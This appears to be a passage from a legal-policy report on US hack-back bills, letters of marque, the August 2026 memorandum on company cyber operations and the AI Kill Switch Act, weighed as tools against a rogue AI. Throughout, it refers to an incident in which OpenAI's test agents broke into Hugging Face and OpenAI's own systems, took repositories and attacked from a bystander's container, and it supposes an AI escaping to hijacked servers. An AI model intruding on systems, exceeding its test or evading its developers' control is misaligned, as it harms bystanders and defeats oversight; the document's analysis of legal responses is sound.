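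Criminals already rent this kind of cover. RedVDS, which Microsoft took down in January 2026, supplied fraudsters with virtual machines and hosted its infrastructure on a British provider's servers. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* describes the case as Microsoft's first civil action outside the United States. Microsoft targeted the service itself, but a rogue AI would more likely be one customer among thousands at an honest company. Seizing that company's domains or servers would repeat the No-IP mistake, this time perhaps with hospitals and banks among the customers.

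The hosting company is much better placed to find the AI. If the developer supplied a digital fingerprint of the model's files, the company could search its own storage for a match without showing any customer's data to outsiders. An ordinary fingerprint would miss a copy that the AI had encrypted or changed by even one byte. The company could then look at payment records, unusual traffic and how the customer had opened the account, and suspend that account alone. It could do this under its contract with the customer before anyone went to court, which is what No-IP said it would have done if Microsoft had asked.

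## US bills to legalise hacking back, 2017 to 2026

A hosting company can suspend a customer without going to court, but some hosts will ignore requests to do so, and a few will be working with the attacker. Some members of Congress have therefore proposed letting private parties enter attackers' computers, which federal law generally makes a crime. Bills of 2017 and 2019 would have given victims of an intrusion a defence to criminal charges for hacking back, which means entering, disrupting or damaging a computer outside one's own network in response to an attack. Bills of 2025 and 2026 would let the president license private hackers to attack foreign targets. None of these bills has become law, and their sponsors had human attackers in mind.

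### A defence for victims

In October 2017 Representatives Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, and Kyrsten Sinema, then an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017) in the House. Graves reintroduced the bill in June 2019 with a new set of cosponsors. The *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019) has the same operative text and differs mainly in a statistic.

The bill would have added two exceptions to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The smaller one concerned beacons, programs hidden in a file that report where the file is if someone steals it. It would have covered only beacons that started out on the victim's own computer and did not destroy data, impair the thief's system in any essential way or deliberately open a back door.

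The larger exception was a defence to criminal prosecution for what the bill calls an "active cyber defense measure". To qualify, a measure had to meet these conditions:

- A "defender", meaning the victim of a persistent unauthorised intrusion into its own computer, carried out the measure or directed it.
- The measure consisted of entering the attacker's computer to gather information.
- The purpose was to identify the attacker for the authorities, to disrupt continuing activity against the victim's own network, or to watch the attacker's behaviour in order to improve defences.

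The bill is unclear on whether a victim may disrupt an attack. It covers access "to gather information in order to" disrupt one, so a court might let the victim look for a way to stop the attack but not switch anything off.

A victim would have lost the defence by doing any of the following:

- intentionally destroying or disabling information on someone else's computer, unless the information was the victim's own;
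- recklessly causing physical injury, or financial loss of the kind that section 1030 lists;
- creating a threat to public health or safety;
- intentionally doing more on an intermediary computer than the reconnaissance needed to trace the attack;
- intentionally gaining intrusive or remote access to an intermediary computer;
- intentionally causing a lasting disruption to someone's internet connection, with resulting damage;
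- affecting a government computer or one that holds national security information.

An intermediary computer is one that the attacker uses to launch an attack or hide its origin, but does not own or mainly control. The bill would have allowed some reconnaissance on such a computer but no remote access to it, which seems to leave only scanning it from outside. The limit on financial loss is also tight, because the cost of the owner's investigation can count towards the $5,000 threshold in section 1030.

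Before acting, a victim had to notify a cyber task force at the FBI and wait for the FBI to acknowledge receipt. The notice had to describe the breach, the intended target, and the steps the victim would take to preserve evidence and protect intermediary computers. The bill set no deadline for the acknowledgement, which did not count as approval. Victims could also ask the FBI to review their plans in advance under a two-year pilot programme.

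The defence would have applied only to prosecution under section 1030. An American targeted by a measure could still have sued for compensation or an injunction, and the bill did not affect state or foreign computer-crime laws. The protection would have expired after two years, and the Justice Department would have had to report to Congress annually on how many notices victims filed. The bill's findings say that only "qualified defenders with a high degree of confidence in attribution" should use these techniques, but its operative text sets no test of a defender's skill or confidence.

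### Letters of marque

The more recent bills revive the letter of marque, a government licence for a private party to attack or seize foreign targets. In the age of sail, holders of these letters, called privateers, could capture enemy ships and bring them into port, but they could not simply keep whatever they took. The Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* explains that the ships went through condemnation proceedings before being sold as prizes, and that Congress could set the rules for the proceedings and for sharing the money.

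Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "grant Letters of Marque and Reprisal", in the same clause as the power to declare war, so the bills' sponsors need a statute (University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 11*). The clause began with a proposal by Elbridge Gerry at the Constitutional Convention, which the delegates adopted unanimously, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Supreme Court has mentioned the power mostly when listing Congress's war powers, but has observed that the Constitution places no restrictions on it.

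The United States last issued letters of marque in 1815, according to *America Wants to Hack the Planet* (Uren, 2025), an edition of a cybersecurity newsletter. In 1856 Britain, France and other powers meeting in Paris agreed in the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* that "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". The Declaration binds only the states that join it, and the United States never joined.

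The United States objected that the Declaration did not go far enough. In 1861 William Seward, the secretary of state, explained in a dispatch, Teaching American History's *Letter to William L. Dayton, Ambassador to France*, that the United States had not joined because other countries rejected an additional rule protecting all private property at sea, except contraband, from confiscation in wartime. Seward was now willing to join anyway, but the Civil War had begun and the attempt failed. Dayton reported in *Mr. Dayton to Mr. Seward* that Britain and France would negotiate only if American accession had no bearing on the conflict with the South.

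The United States later followed the rule against privateering without accepting it as binding. At the start of the war with Spain in 1898, President McKinley confirmed in *Proclamation 413* that US policy was not to resort to privateering. The naval historian Michael Crawford notes that the United States also stayed out of a 1907 Hague convention that aimed to reaffirm the ban.

The Declaration therefore does not stop Congress from issuing letters of marque. It deals with maritime law in wartime, so it would hardly apply to a server anyway. The bigger problem for a cyber privateer is that other countries might not recognise the letter. Letters of marque used to protect captured privateers from being treated as pirates, because other governments accepted them as valid. A British or German prosecutor today would have no obvious reason to accept one.

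### The licensing bills of 2025 and 2026

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, H.R. 4988, in August 2025. Scam farms are compounds, often staffed by forced labour, that run online fraud on an industrial scale. The bill would let the president commission as many "privately armed and equipped persons and entities" as the president thinks necessary. They could use all reasonably necessary means to seize targets chosen by the president, and the targets' property, outside the United States.

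The president must determine that a target, either an individual or a foreign government, is part of a criminal enterprise, or a conspirator associated with one involved in cybercrime, and is responsible for an act of aggression against the United States. The definition of "criminal enterprise" includes foreign governments, so the bill covers far more than scam farms. But it authorises only seizure and does not mention disrupting or disabling computers. Someone who wiped a scammer's server would have to argue that this was necessary to seize something.

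The bill's only safeguard is a bond, which the holder of a letter of marque must post in an amount the president chooses. The bill does not require vetting, records or reports to Congress, and it does not protect bystanders. Uren points out that it also does not specify whether recovered money goes back to victims or stays with the privateer.

Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* on 15 July 2026 as S. 5000, and Representative Tim Burchett of Tennessee introduced it in the House as H.R. 9697. The text that Lee's office posted is more detailed than Schweikert's and clearly covers hacking. Holders of a letter could disrupt, degrade or seize the assets and infrastructure of a "designated cyberthreat" outside the United States, using malware if necessary. A designated cyberthreat is a "foreign individual, group, or entity" that the president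 holds responsible for carrying out or sponsoring attacks on Americans and that is listed in a public registry.

This bill has more safeguards, but they are fairly weak:

- **Qualifications:** the president may issue guidance on who can hold a letter, but does not have to.
- **Bond:** the president sets the amount, and a holder who violates the letter forfeits some or all of it. Nothing directs the money to the people the holder harmed.
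- **Targets:** a holder may not knowingly operate against an American citizen or entity. Foreign bystanders get no such protection.
- **Records:** a holder must log its activities and seizures and keep the log for five years, but has no duty to show it to anyone.

The bill also protects holders from lawsuits over anything their letter expressly authorises, whereas victims who hacked back under the 2017 bill could still be sued. The president may require a holder to hand over up to 15% of what it recovers, to pay for bounties. Lee calls this "splitting the profits with the federal government" (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, 2026). One of the bill's stated purposes is to return stolen funds to American victims, but it contains no procedure for doing so. It also creates nothing like the old condemnation proceedings, in which someone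 other than the privateer checked the capture.

### Where the bills stand

| Bill | Introduced | Furthest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, H.R. 4036 | 12 October 2017 | House Judiciary Committee |
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, H.R. 3270 | 13 June 2019 | House crime subcommittee |
| Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, H.R. 4988 | 15 August 2025 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
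| Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, S. 5000 and H.R. 9697 | 15 July 2026 | Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs Committees |

The 2019 bill had 18 cosponsors from both parties, but ProPublica's *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* page lists no major action after 28 June 2019. The letters-of-marque bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass them first. Uren calls Schweikert's bill a "messaging bill", and people Uren consulted gave it little chance. Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, describes Lee's bill as "going nowhere" by August 2026. That month, the White House set up a programme for company cyber operations without new legislation.

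The Senate Armed Services Committee has backed a more cautious idea. Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) describes a pilot programme in the committee's annual defence bill that would let contractors use their own equipment to break into foreign systems for US Cyber Command. The contractors could only gain access, and the military would carry out any disruption. In June 2026 the House and Senate still had to reconcile their versions of the defence bill.

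### The case for private hacking back

Supporters argue that the police are outnumbered. The 2017 bill's findings cite only 153 federal prosecutions for computer fraud in 2015, and the 2019 version cites 165 in 2017. Schweikert argued in 2025 that current tools "are failing to keep pace" (Office of Rep. David Schweikert's *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025)). Military hackers are mostly busy with other states, according to Joshua Stiefel, who co-chairs a commission on American cyber forces. He told Uren's newsletter that Cyber Command's "plate was pretty full with nation state stuff". Digital Journal reports a similar shortage in Canada, where the signals intelligence agency carries out a limited number of offensive operations each year, few of them against criminals.

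The prosecution figures are weaker evidence than they look. Many computer criminals live where American police cannot arrest them, and hacking their servers would not change that. The figures also leave out operations such as the FBI's removal of PlugX from thousands of computers, which did not depend on a prosecution. But there does seem to be a shortage of enforcement, because the police cannot investigate every intrusion.

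Private companies are also often the first to see an attack, and may already have the tools to respond. According to the findings in Lee's bill, criminals can steal, launder and cash out digital money within hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were just as fast. But a company that sees an attack in time can usually block it on its own network, which is already legal, so hacking back is most useful when the attacker can keep finding new ways in.

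A third argument is that attackers risk very little. According to the 2017 bill's findings, slow law enforcement has led to a "low level of deterrence", and Lee wants privateers to disrupt criminals' operations and seize their assets. Such measures could plausibly deter a gang that wants money, such as TrickBot's operators, who had to rebuild after Microsoft's takedown. A rogue AI might not be deterred, in which case the argument for attacking its servers would depend on whether the attacks stopped it.

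The National (2026) reports that one supporter compared Schweikert's bill to bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws in software. But a company that offers a bug bounty has consented to having its systems tested, while the owner of a privateer's target has not.

### Wrong targets, retaliation and foreign law

Uren identifies three long-standing concerns about private hacking: attacking the wrong party, provoking a foreign state, and interfering with government operations against the same target. Preventing such interference requires deconfliction, which means checking an operation against those of other agencies and firms so that they do not disrupt one another. Uren thinks the 2019 bill could not address these concerns, because almost any company could have been a victim and almost any hacker a target.

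A short list of approved targets would reduce the risk of private hackers interfering with government operations. Uren suggests limiting Schweikert's bill to scam compounds, which the military is unlikely to be targeting. The government would choose the targets and could first check that it had no operations of its own under way against them. But Uren doubts that disrupting scam compounds would achieve much, because the industry is large and decentralised, with no single weak point.

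Even if the president lists the right gang, the privateer still has to work out which servers the gang is using and who owns them. In July 2026, the machine Hugging Face could see belonged to a bystander. The 2017 bill's notice to the FBI might have caught some mistakes like this, but the FBI only had to acknowledge the notice, not check it.

The 2017 bill protects bystanders much better than Lee's bill, since it rules out remote access to intermediary computers and leaves their American owners free to sue. Under Lee's bill, bystanders' protection depends on the terms of each letter. If a privateer wiped a foreign hospital's server by mistake, the hospital could argue that the immunity did not apply because the letter did not expressly authorise this, but it would probably have to do so in an American court.

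The risk of retaliation depends on the target. Breaking Defense reports that some experts fear reprisals against civilian infrastructure, and that Gary Brown, a former legal counsel at Cyber Command, thinks contractors who run operations on their own equipment could become legitimate military targets. Kurt Sanger, a former deputy general counsel at Cyber Command, replies that gaining access without doing damage is closer to a minor trespass. Sanger's argument is a reasonable defence of the Senate's pilot programme, but not of Lee's bill, under which private parties would do the damage themselves. A licence does at least let the government decide which foreign states to provoke, whereas the 2017 bill would have left that choice to any company that had suffered an intrusion.

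None of these bills can make hacking legal in another country. A privateer's employee who damaged a server in Manchester could be prosecuted on their next visit to Britain. The 2017 bill's findings advise "extreme caution" about foreign law, and Lee's bill does not address it. The National warns of a backlash from countries that see private American hacking as a breach of sovereignty.

### What the victim of a rogue AI could do

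Under the 2017 bill, Hugging Face would probably have qualified as a defender while the agents were on its servers, if a three-day intrusion counts as "persistent", a term the bill does not define. But the attack came from a container at Modal that belonged to a customer with no part in OpenAI's test. If that container was an intermediary computer, the bill's defence would not have covered Hugging Face entering it, even to copy logs.

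Hugging Face could have argued that the container was no longer an intermediary because the agents had taken "primary control" of it. But the bill requires that control to be the attacker's, and it defines an attacker as "a person or an entity" that is the source of the intrusion. Software is not a person in law, and a court would probably read "entity" as some kind of organisation.

OpenAI is an entity, and the bill's definition of an attacker does not require intent. The bill might therefore have treated OpenAI as the attacker and let Hugging Face break into OpenAI's research cluster to gather information. That would have been strange, because the two companies only needed to compare their evidence.

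The bill's defence covers only access to an attacker's computer. If the AI had escaped from OpenAI altogether and was running itself on hijacked machines, there might be no attacker in the bill's sense, in which case the defence would not apply.

The bill would not have let most victims delete the AI either, because it banned destroying other people's information and the model's files would not be theirs. An AI developer might be an exception. OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, so the company was both a victim and the owner of the model. The ban would not have stopped OpenAI from deleting an escaped copy, but the company would still have had to justify the deletion under a defence for gathering information.

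The bill would have given volunteers who had not suffered an intrusion a defence only if they acted at a victim's direction. It did not require them to have training, so a victim could in principle have directed a crowd like the IT Army.

The beacon provision might have helped most. If one of the code repositories that the agents took from Hugging Face had contained a beacon, and an agent had run it on a machine that could reach the internet, the beacon might have reported back from OpenAI's network and identified the source of the attack days earlier.

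### Whether a letter of marque can name an AI

Schweikert's bill allows action only against individuals and foreign governments, so it could reach a rogue AI only through a person or government behind it. Lee's bill adds groups and entities. Hundreds of agents coordinating through a message board look something like a group, and a president might try to put them on the registry. But the licence covers the "assets, property, or infrastructure" of the designated threat, and an AI cannot legally own any of these. The target must also be foreign, which would be hard to argue for a model that an American company built.

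The bill would work better against a foreign accomplice who knowingly runs the AI on their own servers. The president could designate the accomplice as responsible for the attacks, and a privateer could then disable the servers, which might be useful if the local authorities refused to help. A hijacked server in a foreign dental practice is a harder case, because it belongs to a dentist who is not an accomplice. The bill's definition of a cyber operation covers systems "affiliated with" a designated threat, which could perhaps include hijacked machines, but a court might not read the licence that broadly.

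Even a suitable target would get some warning, because the president has to list the threat in a public registry before anyone can act.

Under Lee's bill, a volunteer could receive a letter without being a victim, but would have to persuade the government and post the bond. People without a letter could earn up to 5% of the assets recovered from a designated threat by supplying information that led to the recovery. For volunteers who are good at tracing stolen cryptocurrency, this would be safer than attacking servers.

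The rewards could also draw privateers away from the server running the model. Unless the president offers a bounty for stopping the AI, a privateer who earns a share of what it seizes has more reason to look for the AI's stolen money. The model may also be the most valuable thing on the server. Lee's bill allows the seizure of digital assets but does not require a privateer to delete or return a captured model, so the operation could end with another copy in private hands.

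Congress could fix the definitions fairly easily by borrowing from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which does not require a threat to have a person behind it. Deciding how to treat the owners of hijacked machines would be harder. The 2017 bill protects them so fully that it would also shield a rogue AI on their computers from private action. Under Lee's bill, a letter of marque that authorised attacks on the AI wherever it ran abroad would remove that protection and also prevent the owners from suing the privateer in an American court.

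## The August 2026 US programme for company cyber operations

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the government to let vetted American companies, under federal control, break into and disable foreign criminals' computers. Unlike the letters-of-marque bills, it needed no vote in Congress, because it relies on an existing exception for law-enforcement agencies in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. No court has decided whether that exception protects a company's staff. The memorandum does not mention AI.

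The plan went further than officials had suggested. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector", but Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said soon afterwards that he was "not talking about" companies "engaged in a cyber offensive campaign" (Defense One, 2026). He described companies giving the government information and tools so that it could respond.

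The White House fact sheet that came with the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), names ransomware, phishing, financial fraud, sextortion and impersonation scams as the problem. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to such crimes in 2025.

### One operation from start to finish

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) covers two kinds of operation. In a "cyber surveillance operation", the company collects information by secretly entering a computer without its owner's permission. In a "cyber effects operation", it manipulates, disrupts or destroys a system or the data on it. Copying a rogue AI's logs would be a surveillance operation, and deleting its model would be an effects operation.

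The National Coordination Center, created by a January 2025 executive order on immigration, runs the programme. Two executive directors oversee it, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

Suppose a foreign ransomware gang has attacked an American hospital chain, and a security company wants to wipe the gang's server. The operation would go roughly like this:

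1. The company signs a contract with one of the two departments, which vets its technical skill, its record in cyber operations, its premises and its staff.
2. The hospital chain passes on what it knows about the attack under a commercial agreement with the company. Federal, state and local agencies can make similar agreements. The company must disclose all of them to the Center.
3. The company fills in a standard template describing the target and what it wants to do, and sends this to the Center.
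4. Law-enforcement agencies, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Treasury, War and Justice check the proposal against their own operations. Officials also check that the target is a foreign criminal group. If the operation is directed at an American or raises other legal issues, the Justice Department reviews it and makes sure it has any court approval it needs.
5. The two directors review the proposal, coordinate with each other, and give the company written approval and directions.
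6. The company wipes the server under federal supervision.
7. The company reports to the Center on what it did.

The order of the checks is partly a guess, because the memorandum leaves the workflow to later operating procedures and a classified annex. *Cyber Offensive*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, also says that some of the details may be in the annex.

The memorandum contains no faster route for emergencies. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in its webinar summary, *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), that companies with more freedom to act quickly are more likely to spoil a government operation. But he adds that checking for conflicts uses up the time this freedom was supposed to save. A chain of approvals involving this many agencies would probably be too slow to stop a theft like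 the one at Hugging Face, which took about two hours, unless the directors had approved a plan in advance.

### The bond, the banned outcomes and the duty to stop

The memorandum allows, but does not oblige, the departments to make a company put up a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The bond does little for bystanders, because a company that followed its directions and still wiped an innocent host's server would probably not have broken its contract, and the memorandum does not require forfeited money to go to the people harmed.

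The two directors may not approve operations that result in "Critical Outcomes", meaning those likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. This should rule out knowingly disabling a hospital's patient systems. It does not rule out causing heavy financial losses, and an operation with a small chance of killing someone could still be approved, because the test is whether the harm is likely. The memorandum restricts only the directors and leaves open whether someone more senior could approve a prohibited operation.

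A company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop, notify the Center immediately and carry out "minimization procedures", which in surveillance law usually means limiting what it keeps and shares about Americans. The memorandum's examples of exceeding the limits are accidentally targeting an American, a computer in the United States or a computer that an American controls. If the company believes that an approved operation may cause a Critical Outcome, the memorandum expressly requires it only to notify the Center, though the operating procedures could add a duty to stop.

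These rules allow an operation against an American if it has the necessary legal authorisation. Jason Kikta, another speaker at the webinar, notes that the duty to stop is meant to prevent companies from hitting Americans by accident, not on purpose. The examples do not include foreign bystanders. The company would still have to stop if its operation spread to a foreign clinic's server outside the plan, unless the directors had approved action against that server.

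### Why the company might not be committing a crime

The memorandum places the programme among federal agencies' "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations", closely copying the wording of the law-enforcement exception in section 1030(f). The theory is that the exception covers the company too, because the company only carries out an operation that belongs to the Justice Department or Homeland Security.

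The company gets so little freedom partly because, if it chose its own targets or improvised on the server, the operation would look less like the agency's and more like hacking back. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told the webinar that companies must follow the government's directions without any discretion if they want protection.

John Carlin had already suggested that the exception could arguably let agencies deputise security firms. Its wording does not require an agency's own employees to do the work, but ComplexDiscovery points out that it does not expressly mention private parties acting under federal direction either. No prosecution or lawsuit has tested the theory, so a company that joins may face criminal liability if a court rejects it.

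The risk of federal prosecution nevertheless seems small. Federal prosecutors have never brought a case for hacking back, even against people who acted without permission, and here they would be charging a company for following the government's written directions. A later administration might be more willing to prosecute, but it would still have to contend with the written approval.

A bigger problem is that the exception covers only "lawfully authorized" activity. Bailey stresses that the memorandum creates no new powers and cannot override the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the surveillance laws. The agency therefore needs an existing power for each operation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* asks which powers the two departments will use, and whether these apply outside a traditional criminal investigation. The FBI's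 warrants for removing PlugX covered computers in the United States, but the programme's targets will mostly be abroad.

Nikita Shah and Emily Harding raise the same issue in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. American offensive cyber operations have traditionally relied on Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the military, or Title 50, which covers intelligence. The FBI and Homeland Security's intelligence office have Title 50 powers but not Title 10 powers. Shah and Harding add that some of the operations might count as law enforcement instead. If the agency lacked the power to wipe a particular server, the company would struggle to claim that power through the agency.

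### Lawsuits, foreign courts and indemnity

Lawyers were asking about companies' legal risks within days of the strategy's release in March. On 9 March, Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* that the strategy's proposal raised "old questions without offering many new answers". In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, written after the memorandum appeared, Aaron Cooper (a former federal computer-crime prosecutor) and Chertoff (2026) still treated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as the main obstacle. They also raised foreign hacking laws and the terms of the government's contracts.

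If subsection (f) covers the company, the company has not violated the Act, and a lawsuit under it should fail. But Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) warns that the company might have to fight a lawsuit to find out how far the exemption goes. The law firm Alston & Bird expects that even a company that wins could face claims under other statutes, tort law or foreign law. The memorandum does not protect the company against any of these claims.

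Taking part in an operation could also cause trouble for a company if the government later prosecutes the criminals. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* lists the duty to disclose evidence to defendants among the problems that the memorandum leaves unresolved. A gang's lawyers might, for example, ask how the company got into the server, and the company would rather keep its methods secret. The firm also says that a company's own AI tools could exceed the approved limits.

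The government could promise to cover a company's losses, but only within limits. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that agencies generally cannot promise open-ended indemnity, because this might commit them to spending Congress has not authorised. They can indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks, a category that usually covers work such as nuclear projects and weapons. The contracting rules do not define the term, so it is unclear whether hacking a criminal's server would qualify.

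The US government cannot protect companies from other countries' civil and criminal laws, and Bailey concludes that "they're buying a lot of risk without much protection". In a later commentary, *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) predicts that executives of companies able to act at scale are unlikely to accept such poorly defined risks. Jen Ellis, who also spoke at the webinar, thinks large companies might subcontract the work to firms without foreign operations, though it isn't clear whether the programme would allow this.

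A company could lose legal powers by joining the programme. Bailey points out that some existing laws let service providers act to protect themselves, but that a provider working as the government's proxy may not be able to use them. This matters for a rogue AI on rented servers because the cloud company hosting it is usually best placed to find it. The company has more freedom to search customers' accounts for its own protection than on behalf of the Justice Department, when it might need a warrant. The memorandum lets companies continue their other lawful defensive work, so a host in the programme would want to keep that work well separated from its work for the government.

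CSIS is more optimistic about the programme, partly because some large companies have intelligence capabilities comparable to a state's. Kikta calls the idea that companies could identify attackers better than the National Security Agency "just farcical". Both may be right, because a company can know more about an attack on its own network without having better intelligence overall. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI and Hugging Face held the evidence that identified the source of an attack.

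Shah and Harding want Congress to give participating companies blanket legal protection at first and reconsider it after a year. They also recommend a list of approved targets, plans to protect employees from retaliation, and starting with limited operations, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. Legal protection would probably attract more companies, but under blanket protection innocent hosts would have nobody to sue for damage and would go uncompensated unless Congress also set up a fund.

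### How far the programme had got by late 2026

The two directors had 60 days to write the operating procedures. Paul Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain* puts the deadline at 11 October. The directors can approve only operations that comply with these procedures, so the programme cannot properly begin without them.

Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and moving to fill the leadership posts. Payment and legal protection for companies remained unresolved. It is not publicly clear whether the procedures were finished on time, but the leaders were supposed to write them, so it seems unlikely the programme was ready for operations in mid-October.

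The memorandum sets aside no money, and its implementation depends on the funds available. Hardy wrote an article in September about the missing pay arrangements. Leiserson could see the point of spending billions on contractors to get results within a year, though he wasn't sure he would agree with it. He had not seen the administration propose a budget for this. The agreements for sharing threat information are "commercial", so victims might pay companies to propose operations against their attackers. That could help with funding, but it would also give companies a reason to propose operations that their clients want and the public does not need.

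The directors must send their first status report to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director within 180 days of the memorandum, by 8 February 2027. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would temporarily serve as national cyber director while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaited Senate confirmation. Clayton already had AI duties in addition to running national intelligence, so one of the report's recipients will have a reason to ask about rogue AI.

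A separate pilot programme in the Senate Armed Services Committee's annual defence bill, *S. 4784* (2026), would let military contractors break into foreign systems but not disrupt them. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026), only uniformed personnel may currently do the hands-on hacking in military operations, even when contractors supply the tools.

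Breaking Defense reported in June that US law did not permit contractors to carry out disruption themselves, and that changing this would take action by Congress and new department policy. The August memorandum still lets companies disrupt and destroy systems, but under law-enforcement agencies instead of the military. It therefore relies on a more ambitious legal theory than the Senate's proposal does, even though only the latter involves new legislation.

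### Whether a rogue AI can be a target

The programme allows operations only against a "Cyber-Enabled Transnational Criminal Organization", which means "any foreign group that conducts cyber-enabled crime" against the US government, Americans or American interests. The memorandum does not define "foreign", "group" or "cyber-enabled crime". Bailey worries that the government could stretch the programme to other purposes because the crimes it covers are not clearly limited. Bailey could not rule out surveillance of foreign groups that try to influence American politics.

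The definition excludes a group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. A gang that works for a government only some of the time still meets the definition, so the exclusion is narrower than the ban on targeting state-associated groups that CSIS takes it to be. Officials must assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This presumption avoids some of the months of intelligence work that CSIS fears, but makes an accidental attack on a foreign state's hackers more likely.

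**An AI that escaped from an American laboratory** would probably not be a lawful target. It is hard to call an American company's model a foreign group, even if it has copied itself to a server abroad. If it is still on a computer in the United States, or on one that an American controls, an operation would also need whatever authorisation American law requires. An AI's break-in may also not be a crime if no person intended it. Hundreds of cooperating agents might look like a group, but the memorandum does not specify whether a group can consist entirely of software.

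If the rogue AI is a foreign model acting alone, the word "foreign" fits better, but the other problems remain. If the model escaped from a foreign company by accident, the company is not conducting crime, and the model may not be a "group". The directors could argue that the definition should cover anything foreign that behaves like a criminal gang, but that would stretch a programme whose stated purpose is to fight criminal organisations.

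The directors might not know at first whether people were behind an attack. The memorandum specifies what they should assume about a group's links to a government, but not what to assume when there may be no group. They could reasonably suspect a human gang and approve surveillance to find out. If the surveillance showed an AI acting alone, they would have little basis for approving a second operation to delete it.

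The programme best fits **foreign criminals who knowingly host an AI**. If a gang rents servers for an AI and uses it to rob Americans, the gang is the target, and the company can destroy the data on the gang's servers, including the model. It is less clear whether the programme covers a single accomplice, because one person may not count as a group. If the accomplice only provides a server and takes no part in the AI's attacks, the directors would also have to decide whether this counts as conducting crime.

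Surveillance operations are meant to collect information, and companies might want to keep what they find. The memorandum does not specify what a company must do with a copy of a dangerous model, so the contracts or operating procedures would have to require the company to hand over or delete the copy.

A foreign dental practice that does not know an AI is running on its hijacked server is not a criminal group, so the programme cannot target the practice. Its server is less protected, because the definition limits whom an operation is against but does not require the target to own the computer. If a gang controls the AI, the directors could perhaps approve wiping the practice's server as part of an operation against the gang. If nobody controls the AI, there is no gang to name, so there is probably no lawful operation.

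The memorandum does not require anyone to ask the dentist first, give notice afterwards or pay for the damage. But it requires the programme to comply with US international obligations. The directors might therefore ask the dentist's government for help before approving anything, though phoning the practice would often be simpler.

### Volunteers

Unpaid or unvetted volunteers get no legal protection from the programme. Only a private American company that the government has accepted can take part, and it needs written approval for each operation. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, states that the memorandum does not authorise vigilantism.

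Volunteers could form a company and apply, since the programme is meant to include small firms. They would need to pass the vetting, show a record of successful cyber operations and possibly find $1 million for the bond. A group that had just formed in response to a rogue AI would have little chance of doing this in time. It could send its evidence to a participating company or the FBI, but it could have done that before the memorandum.

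## Bills that would let a government order an AI shut down

A government that can order a server's operator to switch off a rogue AI does not need to break into the server. Politicians in Washington and London proposed such powers in 2026. The American bill was still in a House committee in late November, and the British government rejected the London proposal in September. Both proposals depend on finding a company that controls the computer running the AI and has to obey the order. There may be no such company if the AI is running on hijacked machines.

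### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach brought the bill publicity but probably didn't shape its text, because the copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July.

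The bill applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties under it only if all of these are true:

- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one;
- it offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

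The bill would exempt companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, so the bill's coverage could change a lot.

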